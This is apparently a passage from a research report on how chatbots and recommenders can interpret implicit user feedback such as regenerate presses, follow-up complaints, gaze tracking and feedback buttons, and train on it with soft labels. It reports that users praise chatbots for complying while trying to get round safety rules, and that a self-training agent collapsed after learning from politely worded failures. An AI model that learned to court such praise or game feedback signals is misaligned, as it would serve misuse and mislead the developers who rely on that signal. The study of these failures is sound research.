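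A single model for all users predicted satisfaction hardly better than chance, even when it had the user's intent as an extra input. To see how this can happen, suppose scrolling lowers satisfaction from 80% to 60% among people who want music at once, and raises it from 60% to 80% among people who are browsing. If the two groups are equally large and half of each group scrolls, 70% of users are satisfied in each group, and 70% are satisfied among both those who scroll and those who don't. In a simple model that adds separate effects for scrolling and intent, both estimated effects will therefore be zero.

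Training a separate model for each intent worked much better than training a single model, but some intents had little data. The best model estimated separate effects for each intent but assumed they were similar across intents, so data from common intents could improve predictions for rare ones. It was over 20% more accurate than the single model and beat the separate models for seven of the eight intents. The useful signals also varied by intent. The time a user took to find something to play was informative when they wanted to reach saved music quickly, but not when they wanted background music. Saving or downloading tracks mattered more when users were exploring an artist.

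Bénédict and colleagues repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with about a million users, and found the same effect, but weaker. In their example, someone who watches several trailers and leaves may be choosing a film for a family evening. Only 3% of people who saw the survey answered it, and it appeared only in desktop browsers, which account for a tenth of Videoland's sessions. The weaker result may therefore reflect the sample as well as the difference between films and songs.

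In both studies, participants reported their intent when asked, but a working system usually has to infer that too. Chatbots have an advantage because users type what they want. Whether the user asked for a toast or a film's release date changes what a press means, as the earlier calculation showed. But the request seldom shows whether the user wants one usable text or a range of ideas.

A user's history might fill this gap, although the evidence so far is slight. Wu tested written user profiles by predicting one real decision for each of 100 Reddit authors from their unrelated earlier posts. With the profiles, 61 predictions were correct, compared with 58 for a model given no information about the author.

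### The next message

Users often follow a bad reply with a message, which can reveal a motive that a button press leaves unclear. Liu and colleagues sorted such messages into five kinds of feedback, which we can illustrate with the toast:

| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Lovely, thank you" |
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant a toast from all of her colleagues" |
| Pointing out a mistake | "That's the wrong name" |
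| Pointing out a mistake and correcting it | "Her name is Anna, not Hannah" |
| Asking for something missing | "Can you add a line about her garden?" |

The last four count as negative, which is sometimes too harsh. One user in the data called an answer good and asked the chatbot to continue from step 17, and the researchers classified that request as negative. Someone who asks for a line about the garden may likewise be pleased with the rest of the toast.

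The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labelling error. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative, and praise was rare. When two researchers labelled the same messages as praise, criticism or neither, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

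GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, did much worse. It chose correctly among praise, criticism and neither for 55% of the messages, and among all six labels (the five kinds of feedback and "no feedback") for 49%. When it only had to detect feedback, it found 36% of the cases, and 61% of the messages it flagged were real feedback. Current models would probably do better, but a company should still measure these errors on its own conversations, especially if it retrains a model on the labels every night.

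Even praise that a classifier detects correctly can be misleading. The researchers took 1,000 requests of each kind from each collection and found that those followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise chatbots for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised replies came from conversations where users were trying to get round a chatbot's safety rules and praised it to encourage further compliance. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests followed by praise were on average the clearest and most demanding, so the praise may have been sincere. A system that rewarded all praise equally would learn partly from people trying to misuse it.

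### Does the content of a complaint help?

A complaint that explains what went wrong should be more useful for training than just the label "bad". To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 requests, with or without the user's complaint, and trained smaller models on those replies. The table shows scores for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench uses longer, harder ones from real users.

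| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praised replies and away from criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to requests that led to a complaint, written without it | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New replies to the same requests, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones. With a second model, Mistral-7B, it again gave the best score on the short questions, but its score on the hard ones was the worst only among the three sets of new replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already contain clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. For example, if a user asks for a toast of exactly 200 words, a chatbot that has learned from other people's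 complaints to keep toasts short might write fewer.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who devised the categories that Liu and colleagues used, argue that the scoring is at fault. Both benchmarks rely on an AI judge, which may fail to detect that a reply has fixed the user's problem. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked two models to improve the criticized replies. Including the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

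They then looked at the cases where only the reply written with the complaint had solved the problem. An AI judge that saw both replies, but not the complaint, picked the right one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. In the other cases it chose the failed reply or called a tie. The researchers also planted errors in good replies, and found that replies written without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to substance. An AI judge was less accurate on errors that it couldn't fix without help. Because users' complaints concern the problems that such a judge misses, a company that relies on one could conclude that the complaints are worthless.

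This objection to the scores in the table is serious but doesn't overturn them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual replies rather than training a model. They first removed about half of the complaints because they expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. They counted a problem as resolved if another AI judge rated the reply as addressing the complaint, which favours replies written with the complaint in view. Human checkers agreed well with this judge on the planted errors (0.81 on the scale above) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

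The planted errors also show how much a user gives away by typing instead of pressing a button. The models received either no feedback, a bare statement that the reply was wrong, a description of the problem, or an explanation of how to fix it:

| Feedback | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| "Something is wrong" | 90% | 60% |
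| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Pressing "regenerate" means, at best, "something is wrong", and in these tests something always was. If the user only wanted another version of a good toast, acting as if something were wrong could make it worse.

### Mouse and eye movements

Some users don't type or copy anything, but they still move the mouse and read. To predict people's preferences from such data, Chang and colleagues had participants choose topics they wanted to learn about and ask chatbots at least three questions. In the main test, two answers appeared side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the participant's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

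People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Gaze was more informative than mouse movement for short answers, because the mouse often stayed still, but long answers made people scroll, and the mouse then roughly followed their eyes.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% |
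| Both | 64% |

The test used 695 comparisons. The researchers excluded 24 of the 83 participants for poor work, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the results depend heavily on a few readers. The 64% is probably also a little too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without that selection, the same kind of model scored 61%.

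The setting was also unusual, because participants knew they would have to choose between the answers, while ordinary chatbots mostly show one reply at a time. A smaller test was closer to normal use. It asked whether people preferred the current answer or the previous one. Using behaviour raised accuracy in that test from 52% to 63%, but on only 248 comparisons.

Better predictions didn't always lead to better training. Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and an AI judge scored the models' answers out of 10. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, those from the mouse and gaze by 0.19, and those from the mouse without gaze by 0.35. The researchers suspect that the model fitted noise in the webcam data.

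### The cost in privacy

Each of these methods requires a company to watch its users more closely. Interpreting a user's next message means reading it, whereas a log of button presses doesn't reveal what the conversation was about. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and Liu and colleagues warn that training on such conversations may leak private information. A record of someone's gaze could show which line of a medical answer they kept returning to, even if they never asked about it.

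Chang and colleagues obtained consent, stored no video and removed participants' identities, but they warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission. Videoland asks for consent and lets users limit tracking, as European data protection law requires. Asking for consent protects users, but it also limits the data to people who agreed, who may behave differently from the rest.

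The benefits don't justify every kind of tracking. In the main test, adding the webcam to the mouse data produced about ten more correct predictions out of 695, and it made the trained models worse. Recording that someone copied the first toast is much less intrusive, and the app can do it without storing the toast. In the illustrative calculation, that one event lowered the estimated chance that the toast was at fault by about 25 percentage points.

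## Asking the user or changing the buttons

A company can find out why someone pressed "regenerate" by asking them, which is less intrusive than tracking their eyes. But a question interrupts the user, so the company should ask only when the answer is useful enough to justify the interruption.

### The value of an answer

Suppose the company has to decide whether to record a press as a complaint about the reply. Wrongly recording a complaint costs 4, because it trains the chatbot to avoid good replies, and missing a real fault costs 3. These costs are illustrative, like the chances of a fault, which come from the earlier example:

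| Reply | Chance of a fault after a press | Average cost of recording a complaint | Average cost of ignoring the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday toast | 35% | 0.65 × 4 = 2.60 | 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 |
| Factual answer | 65% | 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 | 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 |

If the company doesn't ask, its best choice is to ignore the press for the toast, at a cost of 1.05, and to record a complaint for the factual answer, at a cost of 1.40. If users always answered correctly, asking would reduce both costs to zero. The company should therefore ask about the toast only if the interruption costs less than 1.05, and about the factual answer only if it costs less than 1.40.

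With these costs, recording a complaint is the better choice when the chance of a fault is above 4/7, or about 57%. Asking the user is worth the most, 1.71, at that threshold, and worth nothing when the company already knows the answer.

Decision theorists call this the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that can either act on a vague request or ask about it first:

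value of a question = average value of the best decision after the answer − value of the best decision now

The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, it acts.

Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. This rule gives the same result for the toast and the factual answer, because the system's confidence about whether the reply was at fault is 65% in both cases. But if the penalty for interrupting the user is 1.2, asking is worthwhile only for the factual answer.

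Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate what the user might want and how the user would answer each question. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They call it parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence level, but someone still has to assign values to the user's time and to each outcome. The researchers set these values themselves in the tests, giving 1 point for a correctly guessed animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one.

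### When answers are wrong or missing

Unreliable answers are worth much less. The table shows the value of asking if users give the right answer a certain share of the time, whether or not the reply was at fault:

| Correct answers | Value of asking about the toast | Value of asking about the factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.40 |

If users' answers are correct 70% of the time, a user who says the toast was at fault raises the company's estimate of the chance of a fault from 35% to 56%. This is still below the 57% threshold, so the company would ignore the press whatever the user said, and it has no reason to ask.

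How reliable an answer is also depends on the question. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) notes that people may make mistakes when they compare two similar responses. Users asked which of two toasts is better will therefore make the most mistakes when the toasts are about equally good, although those mistakes also do the least harm.

Many users won't answer. If one in ten does, a question about the toast is worth only about 0.1 for each person who sees it, even if every answer is correct, and it interrupts all ten. But this calculation includes only the benefit of labelling one press correctly. An answer may also help the company interpret the same user's later presses or, as with surveys, other people's.

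### How much questions bother people

Psychologists who send people questionnaires several times a day have measured this burden. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports two experiments with students. In the first, 313 participants received either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Those who received nine found the study more burdensome, but their response rate was no lower.

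In the second, 282 students received questionnaires of either 33 or 82 items, three times a day for two weeks. Students didn't find the longer version more burdensome, and it didn't lower the response rate. But those who received it reported less variation in their moods, and their answers showed a weaker link between mood and how outgoing they felt. They may have answered less carefully. If so, a company that monitors only complaints and response rates could miss a decline in answer quality.

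These students had agreed to take part and were paid, so ordinary chatbot users would probably lose patience sooner. In *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding*, a study of this kind, 51 of 67 participants said afterwards that they would prefer fewer days next time, and 34 wanted fewer surveys a day.

The form of the question also affects how much it burdens the user. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways of finding out how people want an assistive robot to behave. Participants who had to choose between pairs of settings made about 41 comparisons in half an hour and found it severely tiring. Commenting freely on a video of the robot was much less of a burden, about as easy as filling in an ordinary questionnaire.

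A question can also save effort when it replaces a harder task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people rated the physical demand of answering a robot's questions at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for demonstrating the task by moving the robot by hand. The researchers found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort. Similarly, tapping "shorter" may be less work for a chatbot user than explaining what is wrong with a toast.

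### Asking before writing the reply

A chatbot can sometimes prevent the press by asking a clarifying question first, such as whether the toast should be funny or solemn. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested how often language models do this. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models first answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. These are the results for four of them:

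| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led to a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |

None of the ten models asked the user to clarify more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Most asked even less often when they received relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but don't act on it, and they suspect that training rewards direct answers.

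The third column weakens the first half of that conclusion. GPT-4.1 also judged about half of the clear questions ambiguous, so asking every time it did so would have interrupted many people unnecessarily. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A low rate of asking isn't always a fault either. A question has little value when a chatbot can simply list all three actresses who played Annie. The chatbot can also write the toast and end by offering a funnier version, which the user can ignore if the toast is fine.

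### A separate control for each motive

A company can also redesign the buttons so that people with different motives press different ones. Suppose the chatbot replaces "regenerate" with two buttons, "replace this reply" and "show me another as well". In the earlier example, users regenerated 172 of 1,000 toasts, 60 because of a fault and 90 because they wanted another version. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of those who want another version choose the second button, 10% of those with a faulty toast choose it by mistake, and everyone else chooses the first. When a user presses the first button, there is a 64% chance that the toast was faulty, compared with 7% for the second. Since 64% is above the 57% threshold, the company can record presses of the first button as complaints and ignore presses of the second, without asking anyone.

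E-mail programs use this idea when they put "unsubscribe" beside "report spam". If "report spam" were the only button, people would also use it for newsletters they had signed up for and grown tired of, and the filter might start hiding those newsletters from people who still want them.

YouTube lets users explain why they rejected a video. According to its help page, *Manage your recommendations & search results*, someone who marks a video as "Not interested" can then select "Tell us why" and choose between "I've already watched the video" and "I don't like the video". Someone who picks the first reason may have enjoyed the video and want more like it. A separate control stops recommendations from a channel. Users can also pause their viewing history, which YouTube suggests doing when they research a school project on a topic that doesn't interest them.

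Spotify has a control for music that people play but don't want more of. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that the company's systems used to treat everything a person played as a sign of their taste. This failed when people played music to fall asleep, put on songs for their children or shared an account. One employee who worked on recommendations found that sleep music made up over 30% of their listening and filled their weekly playlist of suggestions.

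In February 2023 Spotify began letting users exclude a playlist from their "taste profile", the record it uses to recommend music. The exclusion covers past plays as well as future ones, because someone who had played white noise every night for a year might otherwise wait months for their recommendations to change. The same songs still count if the user plays them outside that playlist. Spotify also decided not to guess what other music the user might want to exclude, since that would be another uncertain inference.

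By October 2023 more than 20 million people had used the control, and on average they played about 4% more recommended music than before. The control may not have caused the increase, since people who look for such a setting may already have been getting more interested in recommendations. The 4% figure also measures listening rather than satisfaction. Spotify had run a randomized test before launch and reported that people who used the feature played more music, but those people had also chosen to use it.

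Since October 2025 the control has also covered single tracks, according to Vice's *Spotify now lets you exclude songs from taste profile*. Spotify's current help page, *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, says only that excluded music will have "less impact" on recommendations. It also explains how to include the music again.

An undo button helps in a similar way, because a user who presses "regenerate" and immediately restores the first toast probably pressed it by accident or to compare. But when an app keeps both versions, the press by itself is weaker evidence of a fault, so the company has to wait to see whether the user undoes it.

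### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Separate controls help users only if the system responds to them. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the largest public test of this, the *Quantitative study*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to groups and added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Depending on the group, the button secretly sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the person's watch history, or nothing. Another group never saw the button.

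The analysis covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged whether the videos in about 44,000 of these pairs were too similar, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the rest.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that YouTube's "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "not interested" prevented only 11%. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* points out that the two more effective controls, for blocking a channel and for removing a video from the watch history, resemble instructions. The two weaker ones resemble expressions of taste, which leave YouTube to work out what the user wants.

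YouTube disputed the findings. A spokeswoman told The Hill, in *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla hadn't considered how YouTube's systems work. They disagree about what a press means. Mozilla counted any later recommendation of a similar video as a failure, while YouTube treats a press as a judgment of one video or channel. Mozilla conceded that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic for good. Users may still expect more than they get, since 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed had noticed no change after using the controls, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*.

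### Later tests with simulated users

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result from simulated users. Each one watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic and then tried 40 times to get rid of such videos, always by the same method. The table compares the two studies:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
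|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

Both results may be right. The simulated users repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else on it. Mozilla's participants who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and they could keep watching similar ones. Mozilla also counted the recommendations beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any method. "Not interested" may therefore do little for someone who presses it once but work for someone who keeps using it. However, the simulation had only five users for each combination of topic and method.

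Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did a similar test on TikTok. They copied an account's viewing history to new accounts so that they could treat identical accounts differently. In one experiment with accounts that had watched cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if the account kept watching them, 16% if it skipped them and 4.75% if it marked them "Not interested". Across 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five.

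Some accounts then started watching the topic again. It returned in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had skipped it, and in 5 of 15 for those that had used "Not interested". A user who had grown tired of cooking videos and later regained interest would want this, but it would harm someone who is trying to give up betting and watches one video in a weak moment. TikTok could tell these users apart more easily if it offered one control for "not now" and another for "never again".

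### What the controls miss

People are less likely to use controls that are hard to find. TikTok puts "Not interested" in the share menu or behind a long press. When Liu and colleagues surveyed American YouTube users, 44% didn't know that the site had a "Not interested" button, but 83% of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it. Mozilla's participants gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos with the extension's one-click button, and 37 with only YouTube's own controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. When Mozilla left out everyone who gave feedback more than 50 times, the difference was significant (50 against 23).

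A menu also limits users to the reasons its designer thought of. Someone who likes cooking videos but has seen too many this week can't say so with the two reasons YouTube offers for rejecting a video. Li and colleagues found that people used buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to remove inappropriate content or make their feed more relevant, and relied more on deliberate skips and clicks to get variety. An "other" option with a text box would help a designer discover missing reasons.

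Even with the right options, people can give the wrong reason. They may tap the first item to close the menu, or choose "missed the request" because they think it makes the chatbot try harder. Showing the reasons in random order would reveal how many people tap the first one regardless of what it says. The value of asking also depends on which way people err. Suppose half of the users with a faulty toast politely say that they only wanted another version, and everyone else answers correctly. Asking then keeps half the value it would have with perfect answers, because every complaint the company receives is real.

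A chatbot could reduce several of these problems by writing the second toast immediately and showing a few optional buttons beneath it, such as "shorter", "less formal" and "wrong details". Users would have a reason to choose accurately because the next version would follow their choice.

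## Choosing which reactions to train on

After estimating the likely motives behind an action, a developer still has to decide whether and how to use it in training. In the illustrative figures used so far, a regenerated toast has a 35% chance of being faulty in content or style, so labeling it faulty would be wrong 65% of the time and labeling it good would be wrong 35% of the time.

The developer has three better options. They can keep a definite label but give it less weight, so that a wrong label does less damage. They can use the probability itself, 0.35 here, as the label, which is called a soft label. Or they can leave the press out of the training data.

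These options don't have the same effect. Take the earlier 1,000 toasts, of which 250 were faulty and users regenerated 172. Faults made up 35% of the regenerated toasts and 23% of the others. Suppose a reward model can't tell from the text which toasts are faulty, so it learns only the average:

| Policy | Share of toasts the model learns to call faulty |
|---|---|
| Label regenerated toasts faulty and the rest good | 17% |
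| The same, but give regenerated toasts a weight of 0.35 | 7% |
| Use soft labels of 0.35 and 0.23 | 25% |
| Abstain on regenerated toasts and label the rest 0.23 | 23% |

Only the soft labels give the correct figure of 25%. Reducing the weight makes the result worse because it shrinks the evidence of faults, while the 190 faulty toasts that nobody regenerated still count fully as good. Abstaining comes close, but it leaves out the toasts that were most often faulty.

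A soft label works because of how a reward model usually learns. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, where q is the label and m is the model's estimate of the chance of a fault:

loss = −q × log(m) − (1 − q) × log(1 − m)

The loss is lowest when the model's prediction m equals the label q, so a model that sees many similar toasts labelled 0.35 learns to predict 35%. If the estimate used to set the label is wrong, the model learns the wrong probability.

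### Weighting by confidence

Weights are more useful when the amount of evidence varies from one example to the next. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), used them in a recommender for a digital television service, with data from about 300,000 set-top boxes. Watching a show is uncertain evidence that someone likes it, since the viewer may be asleep. Not watching it is even weaker evidence of dislike, since the viewer may never have heard of it. The researchers therefore turned each observation into two numbers:

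preference = 1 if the household watched any of the show, and 0 otherwise

confidence = 1 + α × r

Here r is the number of times the household watched the show, so watching 70% of it once counts as 0.7. The constant α controls how fast confidence grows, and a value of 40 worked well. Confidence is then 1 for a show the household never watched, 41 after one complete viewing, and 81 after two.

The recommender learns a list of numbers for each household and each show, and combines the two lists to predict the preference. It chooses the lists to minimize

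sum of confidence × (preference − prediction)²

over every pairing of a household with a show, plus a penalty that discourages extreme values. An error about a show that the household watched once therefore costs 41 times as much as the same error about one it never watched. The unwatched shows still matter because there are so many of them. Households had watched less than 1% of the possible pairings.

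The television data needed two adjustments. Some video recorders had taped the same show hundreds of times, so Hu and colleagues used a version of the formula in which confidence grows with the logarithm of r. They also reduced r for shows that came on after the viewer had stopped changing channels, because the viewer might have left the room. The third show in a row counted half as much, and the fifth hardly counted.

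The test of the method ranked all the shows for each household and checked where the shows the household watched in the following week appeared in the ranking. It left out shows the household had already watched. An average position of 0% would be perfect, and random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Average position |
|---|---|
| Rank by popularity | 16.5% |
| Treat the amount watched as the preference | 13.4% |
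| Use watched or not watched, with equal weights | 10.5% |
| Use watched or not watched, weighted by confidence | 8.6% |

Confidence weights clearly improved the predictions. But the test measured what people watched, and Hu and colleagues acknowledged that a recommender should also point people to things they wouldn't have found themselves.

Repeated actions are also weak evidence of a preference when they share the same misleading motive, as when someone regularly plays music to fall asleep.

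### Estimating the soft labels

A developer rarely has a table of motives like the one for the toast. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate soft labels from logs of whether users copied a chatbot's replies. They assume that a user copies a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that sort of reply. If L is the chance that the user likes it, and C is the chance that they are inclined to copy it, then Bayes' rule gives

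chance that the user liked an uncopied reply = L × (1 − C) / (1 − L × C)

Suppose users like 75% of replies of every kind and copy only replies they like. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like, but only 10% of the casual replies they like. They would then have liked 37.5% of the uncopied factual answers and 73% of the uncopied casual replies. A system that treated every uncopied reply as disliked would be wrong about most of the casual ones.

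The method trains two small networks on top of a language model, one to estimate L and the other to estimate C. It repeatedly uses the formula to turn their current estimates into soft labels, then adjusts the networks to fit those labels.

The researchers tested it on three collections of chatbot replies with known ratings. They hid the ratings, simulated which replies users would copy, and measured how much of the variation in the true preferences each reward model could explain:

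| Collection | Every uncopied reply counts as disliked | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 79% |

Soft labels helped most when users rarely copied the replies they liked. On UltraFeedback, the gap between the two methods was about 65 percentage points when users copied 10% of those replies, and about 10 points when they copied 90%.

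The paper also proves that the method is unbiased, but only if the estimated probabilities are correct. Data on copying alone may not be enough to get them right. If users copy 10% of a certain kind of reply, they may like all of those replies and copy one in ten, or like one in ten and copy every one they like. Both explanations would produce the same log, but a company could use survey answers to choose between them. The method also assumes that every copy is a sign of approval, so if a user copied a toast to have another chatbot fix it, the method would wrongly count that as approval.

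### What Chai learned from regenerations

Chai's 2023 rule assigned definite labels by counting every regeneration against the reply. Irvine and colleagues compared these labels with ones that recorded whether the user sent another message. With 12 million examples of each kind, training on the regeneration labels lengthened conversations by 21%, and training on the continuation labels lengthened them by 51%. The larger increase is unsurprising, since a reward model that predicts whether people will continue should make conversations longer.

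A 30-day test with new users gave a different picture. Each figure is the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who were still active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The regeneration labels hardly affected conversation length, but they raised retention about twice as much as the continuation labels did. Combining the labels gave the best retention, though its lead over regeneration labels alone was close to the margin of error. So some presses of the regenerate button did mark replies that put people off. But retention isn't the same as satisfaction, as the model of impulsive users showed.

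The labels were useful despite their errors partly because Chai had so many of them. Increasing the number of examples from 1.5 million to 12 million raised the gain in conversation length from 9% to 21%. Chai also limited the harm from wrong labels by using the reward model only to choose among four drafts. A mistake gave the user a worse draft but didn't change the chatbot itself. Using such signals to change the chatbot's behaviour is harder, and Nie and colleagues at Meta say that how to do this well with reinforcement learning is still an open question.

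### An agent that trains on its own work every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model changes its own behaviour every day in response to users. The experiments used a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and in one case another with 1.7 billion. Working as an agent, the model carried out 30 tasks a day for simulated users, who commented on the results. A judge then accepted some of the attempts, which the paper calls lessons, and the agent trained overnight to repeat them. The 127 runs lasted from a few days to a year.

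Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The benchmark scores each purchase by how well it matches the request. Kongsilp regularly tested the agent on 50 tasks it never trained on, with scores from 0 to 100.

The first experiment compared different judges. The agent started at about 13, and these were the average scores after 14 days:

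| Who chose the lessons | Average score |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | 63 |
| A fixed rule that always knew whether the user had expressed approval | 42 |
| The agent itself | 27 |
| The agent itself, after reading the user's comment | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

An agent that judged its own work improved to about 55 after a week, then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp kept running the version that also read users' comments, and after a year its average score was 5.

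Kongsilp therefore built a separate model to score users' reactions. Its input is the request, the user's comment and what the user did next, but not the agent's work. It scores the attempt 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (partly wrong) or 0 (wrong), or abstains by answering "null" when the reaction is unclear and the agent should learn nothing from it. A score of 80 gives the lesson half weight. Later versions of the model were also trained with soft labels.

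### Three versions of the reaction model

The first version learned from about 45,000 reactions, mostly chatbot users' messages already labeled for satisfaction. In a test with simulated users who reacted plainly, four of five runs reached scores between 34 and 59 after 14 days, though no run had more than seven lessons. But this version gave the top score to "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", which a user might well say after a failure.

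For the second version, a larger language model labelled reactions from many kinds of conversation and wrote difficult ones, such as sarcastic or politely unhappy comments. The small model learned to match the larger model's probabilities for all five answers, so that it would also learn how doubtful each case was. Kongsilp then set a confidence threshold to keep false accepts (failed results that the system counts as approved) to about 3%. Below the threshold, the model answered "null".

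This version then scored the reactions of more realistic simulated users, who sometimes gave up politely. Two of the five runs did well, reaching 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night and never recovered. Each of these had trained on one to three failures after which the user had thanked the agent. In one case, the agent bought nothing for a user who wanted loafers, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The reaction model scored this 100, with 92% confidence.

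"Collapse" here means that the agent almost stopped buying anything. Before training, the agent bought something on only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps on the others. Agents trained on the benchmark's own scores bought something 99% of the time, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. Agents that collapsed bought something 4% of the time. In WebShop, the agent was mainly learning or forgetting to finish the purchase, and a harder skill might not disappear as quickly.

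The training method also made these mistakes more damaging. It counted each step of an attempt separately, so a failed attempt of 15 steps had about five times the influence of a successful purchase in three steps. Kongsilp changed the method to count each attempt once and to train only after the agent had five new lessons, but two of five runs still collapsed.

The third version asks two questions. It first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores the attempt only if it is. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and moving on without comment all lead to "null". Kongsilp compared the second and third versions on reactions recorded in the earlier runs:

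| Reactions counted as approval | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Polite complaints and users giving up | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks" | 70% | 59% |

The improvement is probably smaller with unfamiliar users. Kongsilp designed the third version after seeing how the second had failed, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the comment about the loafers. The larger model that supplied the labels was also unreliable. It mistook half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy comments for approval, even though it had written them.

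### What a stricter judge gains and loses

The stricter third version missed more real approvals than the second but let through far fewer failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and assume for simplicity that the rates in the table apply to every success and every failure. The second version accepts 14 successes and about 13 failures, so 53% of the attempts the agent learns from are real successes. The third accepts about 12 successes and one failure, so the share is 94%.

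The advantage depends on how often the agent succeeds:

| Successes in 100 attempts | Real successes among lessons, second version | Real successes among lessons, third version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 76% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% |
| 80 | 95% | 99.6% |

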